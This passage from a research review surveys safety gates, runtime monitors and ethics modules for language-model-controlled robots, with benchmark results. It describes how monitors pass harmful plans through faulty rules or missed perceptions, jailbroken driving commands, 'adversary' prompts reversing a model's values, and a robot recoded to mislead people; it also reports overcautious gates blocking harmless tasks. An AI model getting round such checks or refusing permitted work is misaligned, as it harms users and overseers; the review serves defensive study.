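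*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, April 2026), from the same group, introduces SafeGate, which leaves less of the decision to the language model. The model examines the task, the surroundings and the user in turn for physical, psychological, operational and consequential harm, and lists possible hazards and any missing information. Software then matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance, and fixed rules produce one of three decisions. SafeGate rejects the instruction if a severe hazard cannot be prevented. It defers to a person if it lacks critical information or has no template for a hazard. Otherwise it authorises the task.

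For each authorised task, the software assembles a task safety contract from the templates. The contract contains invariants, which must hold at every step; guards, which must hold before a particular type of action; and abort conditions, which halt the robot as soon as they become true. For "put the knife away", the contract might include the knife rule as an invariant, "the drawer is open" as a guard on letting go of the knife, and "someone is within half a metre" as an abort condition. The software first steps through the written plan and checks it against the contract. If repeated attempts to repair the plan fail, it rejects the task. During the run, it checks the conditions again before and after each action. After a halt, it refuses every further action, so the planner cannot override the halt.

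The main test used 230 instructions. It included two earlier gates that enforce temporal-logic rules, SELP and RoboGuard, which can only accept or reject.

| Method | Safe tasks authorised | Unsafe tasks authorised | Ambiguous tasks deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | n/a |
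| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | n/a |

SafeGate held up only 6 of 83 harmless tasks, far fewer than SafePlan did on its own benchmark. However, the same researchers wrote SafeGate's benchmark and its first set of templates, so the templates may fit these hazards better than those in an unfamiliar home. SafeGate was weak on ambiguous instructions (last column), asking about fewer than a third of them, while GPT-4o alone asked about nearly all. One such instruction was to bring a bottle from the fridge to someone in the bedroom, with no mention of what the bottle contained.

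The benchmark also covers only the decision to authorise, defer or reject. Obi and colleagues tried the contracts on a real robot but describe the results only in general terms, so there is no figure for how often a contract prevents harm or interrupts a harmless task.

### Rules that a language model writes

Templates and expert checks take human effort, and two designs from 2025 try to save it by having a language model write the rules. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, do this between runs. One language model plans, and a second reviews the finished runs and writes rules of the form "whenever this condition holds, the next action must (or must not) be that one". In the video game Minecraft, one such rule was:

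G(has_wooden_pickaxe → X ¬craft_wooden_pickaxe)

This stops the planner from making a second pickaxe. An automaton enforces the rules in the next run, as in the safety chip.

With LogicGuard, an *Inner Monologue*-style planner completed 72% of 100 simulated household tasks, up from 47%. Part of the gain may come from extra attempts, because the second model reviewed only the failed tasks, up to two times. In Minecraft, the share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%, and obtaining a diamond took an average of 35.8 actions, down from 45.5. These are gains in competence more than in safety, since a failed action in Minecraft is typically one the game does not allow.

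If a rule blocks the planner too often, LogicGuard deletes the rule because it assumes the rule is too strict. This is reasonable for rules about pickaxes, but it would be dangerous in a safety gate. If the system had learned a rule against carrying a knife towards people, a planner that kept proposing to do so would eventually be allowed to. Gokhale and colleagues distinguish learned rules from safety rules that experts write, but their experiments used only learned ones.

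*RoboSafe* (2025) writes rules while the robot is working. Before each action, a model that can interpret images lists the visible objects and their properties, such as whether they are sharp. It retrieves similar cases from memory and writes a short test in code, which an ordinary interpreter runs. Switching on a microwave passes if there is food inside and fails if there is a fork. A second check reviews the steps taken so far. If the robot has turned on a stove and not turned it off within the allowed number of steps, the system inserts the missing step, then resumes the original plan.

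The researchers tested RoboSafe in simulated homes with three types of planner, all using GPT-4o. ThinkSafe, one of the alternatives, asks a language model to judge each action, and AgentSpec applies fixed rules that people wrote. The averages were:

| Gate | Unsafe instructions carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% |
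| *RoboSafe* | 4.8% | 89.0% |

ThinkSafe blocked nearly as many dangerous instructions as RoboSafe but made the robot almost useless. RoboSafe lowered the completion rate on harmless tasks by about seven percentage points. It was less effective on long tasks where the danger comes from the order of steps, raising the share of safe plans from 10.0% to only 36.7%. In a demonstration on a real robot arm, RoboSafe stopped the arm from swinging a knife, but only after the arm had picked up the knife.

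### When the rule itself is wrong

A monitor enforces whatever formula it receives. In RoboGuard, a language model writes temporal-logic rules for each scene, and no expert checks them. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, traced every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard to a faulty formula. When the instruction was to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven on with its door open, the model wrote G(¬switchoff(oven)), which forbids turning the oven off. The monitor correctly found that the dangerous plan satisfied this rule. In another case, the model's rule forbade switching off a carbon monoxide detector but not removing it from its socket.

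SafePlan recognised the danger of the oven but refused the whole instruction, including the part about the mitt. Tests with purely safe and purely unsafe instructions don't detect this problem. Taheri and colleagues wrote 97 longer instructions, most of which mixed harmless steps with a harmful one. They counted an instruction as handled correctly if the system did all of the harmless part and none of the harmful part. SafePlan handled 19.6% of the instructions correctly and RoboGuard 16.5%. The team's own system, RuleGraph, handled 83.5% correctly. It splits the instruction into parts, drops the harmful ones, and plans for the rest. It also completed all 40 instructions in a separate harmless set.

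### The knife rule when the camera misses a child

A correct formula can still pass a dangerous action if its inputs are wrong. Suppose a robot has to carry a knife to the sink, where a child is standing half hidden by a cupboard door. The vision software misses the child and records "near a person" as false for the planned position, so the check allows the action.

| | In the kitchen | In the monitor's record |
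|---|---|---|
| holds_knife | true | true |
| near_person | true | false |
| holds_knife → ¬near_person | false | true |

If the software misses a child by the sink, the monitor applies its rule correctly to a wrong input and passes the action. If the robot carries a knife towards a child 100 times and the software misses the child 5 times, the monitor blocks 95 of the actions and passes 5. Improving the formula or the automaton would not change this. Deferring in doubtful cases does not help either, because the record lists the space by the sink as empty and does not mark it as uncertain.

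Yang and colleagues state that the safety chip detects every violation in advance "assuming we have perfect truth value functions". Their experiments could not test this assumption, because they took object states from the simulator or, on the real robot, gave the system direct access to them. SafeGate's benchmark likewise supplied a written description of the scene.

"Near a person" is also a hard proposition to evaluate correctly. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) found that models often describe the walls and furniture in a video correctly but fail to detect whether the robot's body is touching them. They also tend to treat any nearby person as a danger, even when the robot is not moving towards that person. These errors can cause false alarms as well as misses. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems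 via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that converting sensor data into true-or-false propositions is brittle in general. They instead apply temporal logic directly to a neural network's internal representation of the scene, with thresholds calibrated on data.

A logical guarantee is therefore conditional. The robot cannot break a rule, however badly the planner plans, provided that:

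- the formula expresses what people meant;
- the recorded value of every proposition matches the world;
- each action has the effects that the monitor predicts;
- nothing relevant changes between one check and the next.

This guarantee is still useful because it doesn't depend on the planner working correctly, but it covers only dangers for which there is a rule. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes a gate that checks a robot's possible paths. At the top of a staircase, the rule against hitting obstacles was satisfied in all 361 checks, since a drop is not an object. Only a separate rule about the corridor stopped the robot from driving on. The gate was also needlessly cautious, allowing motion in only 56.4% of checks when the path ahead was clear.

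### Judging the camera image directly

A gate can work without propositions. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a fast model that takes in the camera images and the proposed action and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. The system blocks the action if the score is at or below a threshold. One gate screens the instruction, another reviews each action, and a third pauses long actions just before the robot opens its gripper or pours something. The third gate checks for changes since the robot started moving, such as a cat jumping into the basket where the robot is about to drop a dumbbell.

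The tests covered 92 simulated tasks, with three runs each, and 13 tasks on a real arm, with one run each. The figures are the share of runs with actual or potential harm:

| Planner | Simulation, no gate | Simulation, LEASH | Real arm, no gate | Real arm, LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 15.4% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 38.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 15.4% | 0% |
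| Claude Opus 5.5 | n/a | n/a | 23.1% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | n/a | n/a |
| Grok 4.7 | n/a | n/a | 76.9% | 38.5% |

These results are good for current planners. For the two GPT planners that caused the least harm, the gates added only about 4 seconds to a 245-second simulated run. But with zero harmful runs out of 13, the true rate of harmful runs could still be as high as about 20%. LEASH also gives the planner a written safety policy that the version without gates lacks, so some of the improvement may come from the policy. In simulation, the first gate blocked about half of the unsafe instructions, and the planner refused the rest.

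The gates did not reduce the share of tasks that the robot completed safely. On the real arm, the four best planners each succeeded in 11 of 13 tasks with LEASH. The other two tasks were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. The planners did not complete these without the gates either, so their own caution explains at least part of the failure.

### What runs beneath the gate

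Low-level controllers, the programs that turn a command into movement, also enforce limits. Zhu and colleagues describe how these controllers can cap force, power and speed, keep a minimum distance from people, detect collisions and plan paths around obstacles. The controllers work throughout the movement, whereas most gates check only before or after an action. But they don't account for what an object is, so a robot can follow a collision-free path and still put a phone in a bowl of water.

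When one sensor misses a child, a distance limit still helps if it relies on another sensor that detects the child. A force limit works even if no sensor detects the child, because it takes effect on contact. But a force that is harmless from an empty gripper can cause a serious wound when the gripper holds a knife.

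## What an ethics check judges and how one can be built

Speed limits, force limits and rules about knives exist to prevent injury, but a robot can also wrong people without injuring them, for instance by secretly filming them. A module that catches such acts has to return a different kind of verdict from one that predicts accidents.

### Safety verdicts and ethics verdicts

A safety verdict is a prediction of whether an action will cause harm, so events can prove it wrong. If a module gives every knife handover a 5% chance of causing a cut, people can test that estimate by counting handovers and cuts. An ethics verdict is a judgment that an act is wrong even if nobody gets hurt, so counting injuries can't confirm or refute it. People can still check whether the module had its facts right and whether its verdict follows from the principles its designers chose.

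Three requests show how well this distinction holds:

| Request | Safety verdict | Ethics verdict | A fact that would change the ethics verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly film a lodger | No injury expected | Wrong | The lodger has agreed to the filming |
| Take away an elderly person's walking frame | Risk of a fall | Wrong | The owner asked the robot to move it |
| Serve a guest last because of ethnicity | No injury expected | Wrong | The guest simply arrived last |

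A module that only predicts injuries would let the robot film the lodger, who may never find out. Moving the owner's walking frame away from her is both a safety problem and an ethical one. She may fall, but even if she sits safely in her chair all afternoon, the robot has left her unable to get up. If a physiotherapist moves the frame aside for an exercise she has agreed to, the risk of a fall may be just as high, but nobody has wronged her.

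The guest's case is the hardest to detect. Some guest has to come last, so the action is harmless in itself and is wrong only because of the reason for it. That reason appears in neither the camera image nor the proposed action. A module could look for it by changing only the guest's ethnicity in the description and comparing the planner's two answers.

Safety and ethics are harder to separate when the harm is psychological. SafeGate lists psychological harm as a hazard, and a safety module could try to predict the distress a lodger may well feel on discovering the camera. But the filming would have been wrong even if the lodger had never found the camera.

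### How language models handled such requests

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested language models without a robot on requests very close to these three. In one experiment, they changed only the description of a person and compared the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B gave to different actions. SayCan chooses a skill by comparing such probabilities. In the hotel task, for example, a luggage-carrying robot sees two guests in the lobby and has to help one of them.

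On average, GPT-3.5 was slightly more likely to help the white guest, by 0.07 in probability, but the gap varied greatly with the other guest's label. The model was more likely to help a white guest than an Asian, Arab or "African-American" one, but more likely to help a "Black" or Native American guest than a white one. It also treated "Romani" and "Gypsy" guests differently, although both words refer to the same people, many of whom consider "Gypsy" a slur. A check that swapped only one pair of labels could therefore miss discrimination that appears when the same group is given another name.

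Other tasks gave more uniform results. GPT-3.5 nearly always preferred to ask a person without a disability to cook dinner, whether or not the disability was relevant to cooking. Mistral 7B assigned a probability of at least 0.7 to rating Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people as a high security risk. These ratings would also be a safety problem in a patrol robot, because they could expose people to force.

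The other experiment gave 31 harmful tasks to four chatbots available in December 2023 and asked whether each task was acceptable. HuggingChat, which ran Llama 2, accepted 10 of them, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 accepted 8, Gemini accepted 3, and Microsoft's Copilot accepted 1. The only task all four accepted was moving a person's mobility aid out of reach without permission.

All four models rejected a task called "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. A planner's output describes actions and rarely names the wrong they amount to, so a checking module has to infer voyeurism from the combination of a camera, a shower room and a timer.

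Context can also change whether a task is judged acceptable. In one task, the robot was to take a photo to someone and tell them that everything would be safe if they put $200 in the robot's hand. This looks like blackmail in an office, but Azeem and colleagues point out that it might be an ordinary sale in an art gallery.

The researchers count a model as unsafe if it fails a single task, just as an aircraft maker would ground a new design after one critical failure. Nearly any model would fail by this standard, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the overall result. The results are also limited because the models are three years old and each chatbot answered each version of the test only once. When the prompt asked whether a task was acceptable as well as how difficult it was, the share of wrong decisions fell from about a fifth to about an eighth. This favours a separate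 check, since some errors evidently arose because the prompt had not asked about acceptability.

### Explicit prohibitions: the ethical governor

Research on ethics checks for robots began well before language-model planners. In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated an ethical governor for armed drones in a simulator. They took the name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor is a gate between the drone's control software and its weapons, and it works as follows:

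1. The control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". Identification of the target has to reach a set level of certainty.
3. It retrieves the active rules. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. Obligations, which come from the orders, specify when the drone has to use force.
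4. If any prohibition applies, or no obligation does, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason.
5. Otherwise it searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least damage to bystanders and buildings. It blocks the attack if even this damage exceeds the limit for a target of that importance.

In one simulated case, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor allowed the attack after finding a weapon release point that would spare both buildings, although the attack might have killed the people in the taxi.

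The taxi case shows that the governor applies prohibitions and then, as its last step, weighs expected deaths against military value, using a table that people filled in beforehand. Arkin's team invented the values for the demonstration. Anyone who used such a system in earnest would have to decide, without help from the software, how many bystander deaths an attack on a convoy could justify.

For the lodger, a governor would need only a simple rule, which the temporal logic of other gates can also express:

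G(films(person) → agreed(person))

The rule has the same weakness as the knife rule, since the module needs a reliable way to tell whether the person has agreed. This design can handle the guest's case only if the rules can refer to the planner's reasons as well as the scene.

A drone can usually avoid the worst outcome by holding its fire, but a care robot that does nothing may leave someone on the floor. Arkin said in an interview with Robohub that the design should extend to service robots, and that the group had developed an "intervening" governor for health care.

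### Simulated outcomes: the consequence engine

A robot can also predict what each of its possible actions would lead to and choose the one that is best for the people nearby. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built such a robot around a consequence engine, a simulator that runs while the robot moves. In their example, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground and a robot is close by. The engine simulates each action and gives the outcome a danger score, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal:

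| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If all its actions are equally safe for the person, the robot then picks one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, because a slow collision with the robot would keep the person out of the hole.

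The team tested this with small wheeled robots, using one or two of them in place of people and marking out a virtual hole. Every half second the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, each for the next ten seconds. There were three trials:

- Alone, the robot reached its goal and avoided the hole every time.
- With one endangered robot, it left its route, headed the other robot off and then went on to its goal. This also worked every time.
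- With two endangered robots at equal distances from the hole, it saved one of them in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

The robot had time to save at least one of the two endangered robots in every run. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, attributes the 14 complete failures to dithering. The robot started towards one, then turned towards the other, and lost so much time that it reached neither. The two were in nearly equal danger, and the engine chose again every half second, so small changes could reverse the decision.

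The team had deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the two, partly because Winfield thought ethicists should write it. Leaving the rule to ethicists is reasonable if it must decide whose life matters more, but most of the loss came from the robot's failure to commit to either one. A robot that picked one at random and stuck to that choice would probably have saved at least one in nearly every run, without any theory of who deserved rescue. Systems that apply conflicting principles also need a rule that makes them commit to one option.

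These trials tested the idea under favourable conditions. An overhead tracking system supplied every position, the team told the robot where the hole was, and the simulator could not account for unexpected changes in the surroundings. Still, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project that had given real robots any moral principles.

Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* defends the approach on practical grounds, because a machine can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build one that acts from duty or good character. The governor is a partial counterexample, since its prohibitions work much like duties. The consequence engine's verdicts are close to safety verdicts, with an added rule that puts the person's safety before the robot's. If it simulated filming the lodger, it would find no danger. A designer could add a score for loss of privacy,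 but then the verdict would come from the designer's number and the simulation would contribute little.

### Written principles: robot constitutions

Language models made a third design possible, in which people write principles in ordinary sentences and a model applies them. Such a list of principles is called a constitution. *AutoRT* (2024) describes an early use in robotics. In this Google DeepMind system, a large model proposed tasks for robots that were gathering training data, based on what their cameras showed, and then checked its own proposals against a robot constitution. AutoRT's team wrote this constitution by hand, so it covered only the dangers they had thought of.

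In March 2025, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had a model write the rules instead. They also built the ASIMOV benchmark to compare the results, and ASIMOV-2.0 has since followed it. A rule comes from an ordinary photograph in these steps:

1. The team takes a random frame from videos of everyday tasks in homes and offices.
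2. Gemini 1.5 Pro suggests a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to the table.
3. An image generator makes the change.
4. Gemini invents several situations for the new image. A robot might be clearing a dining table, for example, or demolishing a wooden structure. For each situation it writes desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions.
5. It also writes rules that would prevent the undesirable ones. One reads "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

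The team used hospital injury reports in much the same way. From 338,265 US emergency-department cases in 2023, Gemini generated descriptions of how each accident might have happened and which actions would have made it more or less likely. In one scene, a man slices carrots on a mandoline without the guard. These scenes were used for test questions, while the robot constitutions in the experiments used only rules from images. Even so, a six-rule constitution raised Gemini's agreement with the correct answers to the injury questions from 89.7% to 94.7%.

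A program turns thousands of rules into one constitution by going through the list and adding only rules that the constitution does not already cover and that create no ethical conflict. A language model then amends the rules. It invents a situation in which following a rule would be a mistake, rewrites the rule to allow for that situation, and repeats. Asimov's First Law, for example, forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would rule out life-saving surgery. The amended version allows an injury that minimises overall harm.

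Sermanet and colleagues then measured how often a model's verdicts matched the human labels. They did this in a normal mode and in an "adversary" mode, in which the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to obey its constitution. The headline figures are averages of the two modes:

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
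| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from images | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

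Amending the 32 rules raised the average from 68.7% to 80.6%, and the best constitution reached 84.3%. Most of the improvement came in adversary mode. In normal mode, which is closer to how a robot would work, the best constitution was only about four points better than none. In that mode, a two-line constitution about what a good person would do scored higher. Short constitutions leave the judgement to the model, which works well as long as that judgement is sound. Amendment can also make a constitution worse, as it did with Asimov's laws.

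The 84.3% is probably slightly inflated, because it is the highest of 339 scores on the same benchmark. It also combines the two kinds of verdict. People judged whether an instruction was "desirable", which covers taste and manners as well as injury, so a model could get a high score by judging instructions about hot stoves well, even if it judged those about secret filming badly.

In a live demonstration over video, the model correctly objected to using a knife on a hand. It also objected to cutting a banana, because its constitution protected fragile objects, and to cutting an egg, because it classified the egg as a living thing. The objection to cutting the banana was clearly wrong, but Sermanet and colleagues are less sure about the egg, since some people think it is wrong to use animals for food.

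### Letting a person review and rank the rules

In *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025), a person helps set the ethical rules before planning starts. The user describes a task and names broad principles such as privacy or beneficence (doing good for others). A language model turns these into rules for that task and explains each one. The user can then add, delete or rewrite rules, and gives each ethical feature, such as dishonesty, a weight from 1 to 5.

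The language model next translates the rules into planning code, in which ethical considerations change the cost of actions. The user checks this code. A conventional planning program then searches for a low-cost plan and displays it beside the plan it would have produced without the rules, so the user can see what difference the rules made.

The weights let the same principle lead to different plans. If a passenger in a driverless car needs urgent medical help, an unauthorised shortcut may be the right choice, while on a leisure trip the car should follow the normal rules. But as with the scores in Grounded Decoding, the program can break a rule to save effort elsewhere if the penalty is low enough.

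The person does this work in advance, so nobody has to be present when the robot acts, but somebody has to review the rules again for each new kind of task. In an earlier evaluation, the language model successfully generated code in 82.2% of cases. The review also takes more skill than most users have, and Zhong and colleagues concede that their intended users are unlikely to know the planning language. They present a prototype and have not tested whether people judge its plans to be more ethical.

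### Turning an ethical robot against people

Winfield has also made one of the sharpest objections to the whole project. To help people, a robot has to predict what they will do and know what they want, and the same knowledge can be used to exploit them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with two small humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a person. The "person" had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other robot knew, and could point to a button, walk to it or do nothing. It predicted the result of each option and chose the one with the highest value, q:

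- Ethical robot: q = value of the outcome for the person
- Competitive robot: q = value of the outcome for the robot
- Aggressive robot: q = −(value of the outcome for the person)

The ethical robot waved and pointed when the person headed for the wrong button. After a change to one line of code, the competitive robot instead went straight to the correct button. The aggressive robot pointed to the wrong button when the person was about to choose correctly, and otherwise did nothing.

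How far this carries over to language-model robots depends on what the module can do. The consequence engine selects actions, so reversing its values makes it choose harmful ones. A gate that can only block actions is less useful to an attacker, because reversing it would block harmless tasks and allow harmful ones, which is about as dangerous as having no gate. A language-model planner also already has much of the relevant knowledge about people, so an ethics module adds less to its ability to harm them than it did in 2016.

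Some defences are technical. Two people must approve any change to the laws of war in Arkin's governor. Vanderelst and Winfield consider a robot that shuts down unless a secure server confirms its ethical rules, but doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. Sermanet and colleagues similarly suggest comparing a digital fingerprint of the constitution with an official copy. They also propose a physically separate "safety brain" that checks every command from the main model, but have not built one.

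They tested one part of this idea on seven driving commands that attackers had already tricked a model into producing, such as running into a pedestrian. A second model checked the commands against the camera images. It caught five without a constitution or special prompting, and all seven with an amended constitution of 24 rules. The test covered only seven cases and assumes that nobody has tampered with the second model or its inputs. If a robot's only information is text describing a package as a cake, a constitution can't help it detect that the package is a bomb.

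The adversary mode results are also somewhat reassuring, because a long constitution kept most verdicts right even when the prompt had reversed the model's values. A long constitution does not help if someone rewrites it, which takes no programming skill, though an inspector can easily read a change made in plain language. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering cannot prevent misuse and that legislation has to do so.

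### Whose principles the module applies

Someone has to decide what goes into both laws and constitutions. Sermanet and colleagues decline to endorse a universal constitution because rules have to fit local law, culture and workplaces. A factory may want its robots to freeze when a person comes near, but a hospital robot has to work close to people. One rule they generated forbade touching door handles without adult supervision, which would make most robots useless but might suit a clinic. They suggest that people in each setting edit the rules and vote on what is desirable, and that very widely agreed rules could form a shared core.

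On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots, one of nine planned standards for such machines. Stan (2026) reports in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that the robots would have to identify themselves as robots for as long as they are switched on. Users would have to confirm intimate physical contact in advance and could turn off the robot's emotional mode with one touch. The robots would not be allowed to encourage emotional dependence. Each would carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an incident to whoever was responsible.

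The ministry is still at an early stage, taking comments from 3 to 9 December on the plan to draw up the standard. Two days before the proposal, the science ministry issued separate guidelines for research and development. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), these call for ways to suspend or stop a robot by hand and for protecting children, elderly people and people with disabilities from emotional manipulation.

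The planned standard's privacy provisions, which include informed consent and automatic safeguards in private settings, should cover the request involving the lodger. The Xinhua report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) also lists social fairness among the standard's subjects, which might cover the one involving the guest, but it gives no details. Neither report describes a provision that deals directly with taking away a walking frame.

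Many of the requirements concern how manufacturers build the robot, so checking them does not require judging its plans. An inspector can confirm that a switch works or that the robot encrypts its data. A gate could enforce the rule on intimate contact by blocking the action until the user confirms it. The ban on encouraging emotional dependence is much harder to enforce this way, because dependence can grow over months of individually harmless conversations, and a module that checks one action at a time would have no harmful action to block.

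## How a checking module states its uncertainty

The word "safe" from a checking module doesn't show whether the module is nearly certain or close to guessing. Huang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the text the planner receives should describe the module's uncertainty. This helps only if the module's confidence tracks how often it is right and the planner weighs the stated figure properly. Researchers have tested confidence figures on real robots, but the evidence on how language models weigh them comes from other tasks.

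### What a confidence figure should mean

Calibration is how closely a module's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a module judges 200 planned actions, 100 with 80% confidence and 100 with 60%. It is perfectly calibrated if 80 verdicts in the first group and 60 in the second are right. If only 60 and 55 are right, the module is overconfident by 20 points in the first group and 5 in the second. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error, here 12.5 points. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which studies models that control robots' movements, describes this as a common measure.

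To be useful, a checking module must be well calibrated and also give lower confidence to its wrong verdicts than to its right ones. A module that gives every verdict 90% confidence and is right nine times out of ten is well calibrated, but nobody can tell which verdicts to check.

Estimating a module's reliability also requires knowing which of its verdicts were right. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that a reliability estimate is only as good as its reference answers and the inputs used to obtain it. For an ethics verdict, the reference is usually a set of human labels, so 80% confidence can mean at most that 80% of such verdicts agree with the labellers.

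### Where the figure comes from

Many checking modules are language models, and a developer can get a confidence figure from one in three common ways.

**Answer probability.** If a module must answer "yes" or "no" and gives the word "yes" a probability of 0.9, that number can serve as its confidence in that answer.

**Entropy.** This measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the possible answers:

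entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the answers, and p is the probability of each. A split of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and an even split between two answers has 1 bit. With two answers, entropy and the probability of the likelier answer rank cases by uncertainty in the same order, but with more answers the rankings can differ. Suppose a module has to pick the most dangerous of four objects and gives its first choice a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 1 bit if one other object has the remaining 0.5, and 1.79 bits if the other three share it equally.

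**Stated confidence.** A developer can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. One prompt in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) shows a kitchen robot's planner its own answer and asks for its confidence as a percentage, with no other text. This works even when the company that runs the model does not release the model's probabilities. However, the percentage is generated text like the rest of the model's output. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, cites earlier research in which such figures mostly fell between 80% and 100% and were mostly multiples of five.

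Averaging a module's uncertainty over a whole run can hide brief signs of failure, whichever measure of uncertainty the module uses. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) found this in robot control, and found that looking for short peaks separates failed runs from successful ones much better than averaging does.

### KnowLoop: comparing the three on a robot

*Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compares three measures of uncertainty in a system called KnowLoop, which uses LLaVA, an open model that interprets images, to detect whether a step succeeded. The comparison used 142 samples from five tasks, such as putting a sponge in a drawer. The robot's last step had succeeded in 72 samples and failed in 70.

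Three prompts were tested. One described the expected result and asked whether the picture matched it. Another first had LLaVA describe where the objects were relative to each other. The last asked which step should come next, and the previous step counted as successful if the answer matched the plan.

To test whether the figures identified the weak answers, the team ranked the answers by uncertainty, dropped the most uncertain ones a few at a time and recalculated the accuracy of the rest after each removal. The selective score summarises these accuracies, and higher is better.

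| Prompt | Accuracy, nothing dropped | Selective score: answer probability | Selective score: entropy | Selective score: stated confidence | Stated figure produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the expected result | 57.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 46.2% |
| Describe positions first | 66.0% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 68.9% |
| Choose the next step | 29.2% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 58.5% |

Stated confidence was the weakest signal, and LLaVA often failed to give a confidence figure. An uninformative signal would give a selective score close to plain accuracy. Against that baseline, answer probability and entropy helped moderately with the first prompt and hardly at all with the second. Stated confidence scored below plain accuracy, which was 57.1% and 59.0% for these two prompts when LLaVA also had to state its confidence. If anything, LLaVA was wrong more often on the answers it stated with the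 most confidence.

Zheng and colleagues then used entropy and the first prompt on a real robot arm, with GPT-4 as the planner. If the uncertainty was above a threshold of 0.6, the robot asked a person whether the step had worked. When people moved objects or got in the arm's way, it never finished a task without feedback. The table compares KnowLoop with two versions that trusted every answer from the image model:

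| Task | Success, trusting GPT-4V | Success, trusting LLaVA | Success, KnowLoop | Checks referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge onto notebook | 10% | 30% | 70% | 28% |
| Smartphone into drawer | 20% | 50% | 80% | 31.8% |
| Open the drawer | 40% | 10% | 70% | 21.8% |

The person's answers explain only part of the gain. Of the checks that LLaVA still decided alone, 76% to 81% were right, compared with 26% to 58% when the robot trusted all of LLaVA's answers. Entropy therefore picked out many of the bad answers, but about a fifth of the answers that the robot still trusted were wrong. The success rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten runs per task.

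LLaVA is far weaker than current models, whose stated confidence may be more reliable. The experiment covered only success detection, so it did not test whether entropy separates correct from incorrect verdicts about danger.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

KnowLoop's threshold of 0.6 came with no promise about how many errors would get through. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold from labelled examples, so that the error rate stays below a chosen target. With 19 examples and a target of 10%, it works like this:

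1. Collect 19 calibration cases of the kind the module will face, and have a person mark the right answer to each.
2. Run the module on each case. The error score is 1 minus the probability that the module gave to the right answer.
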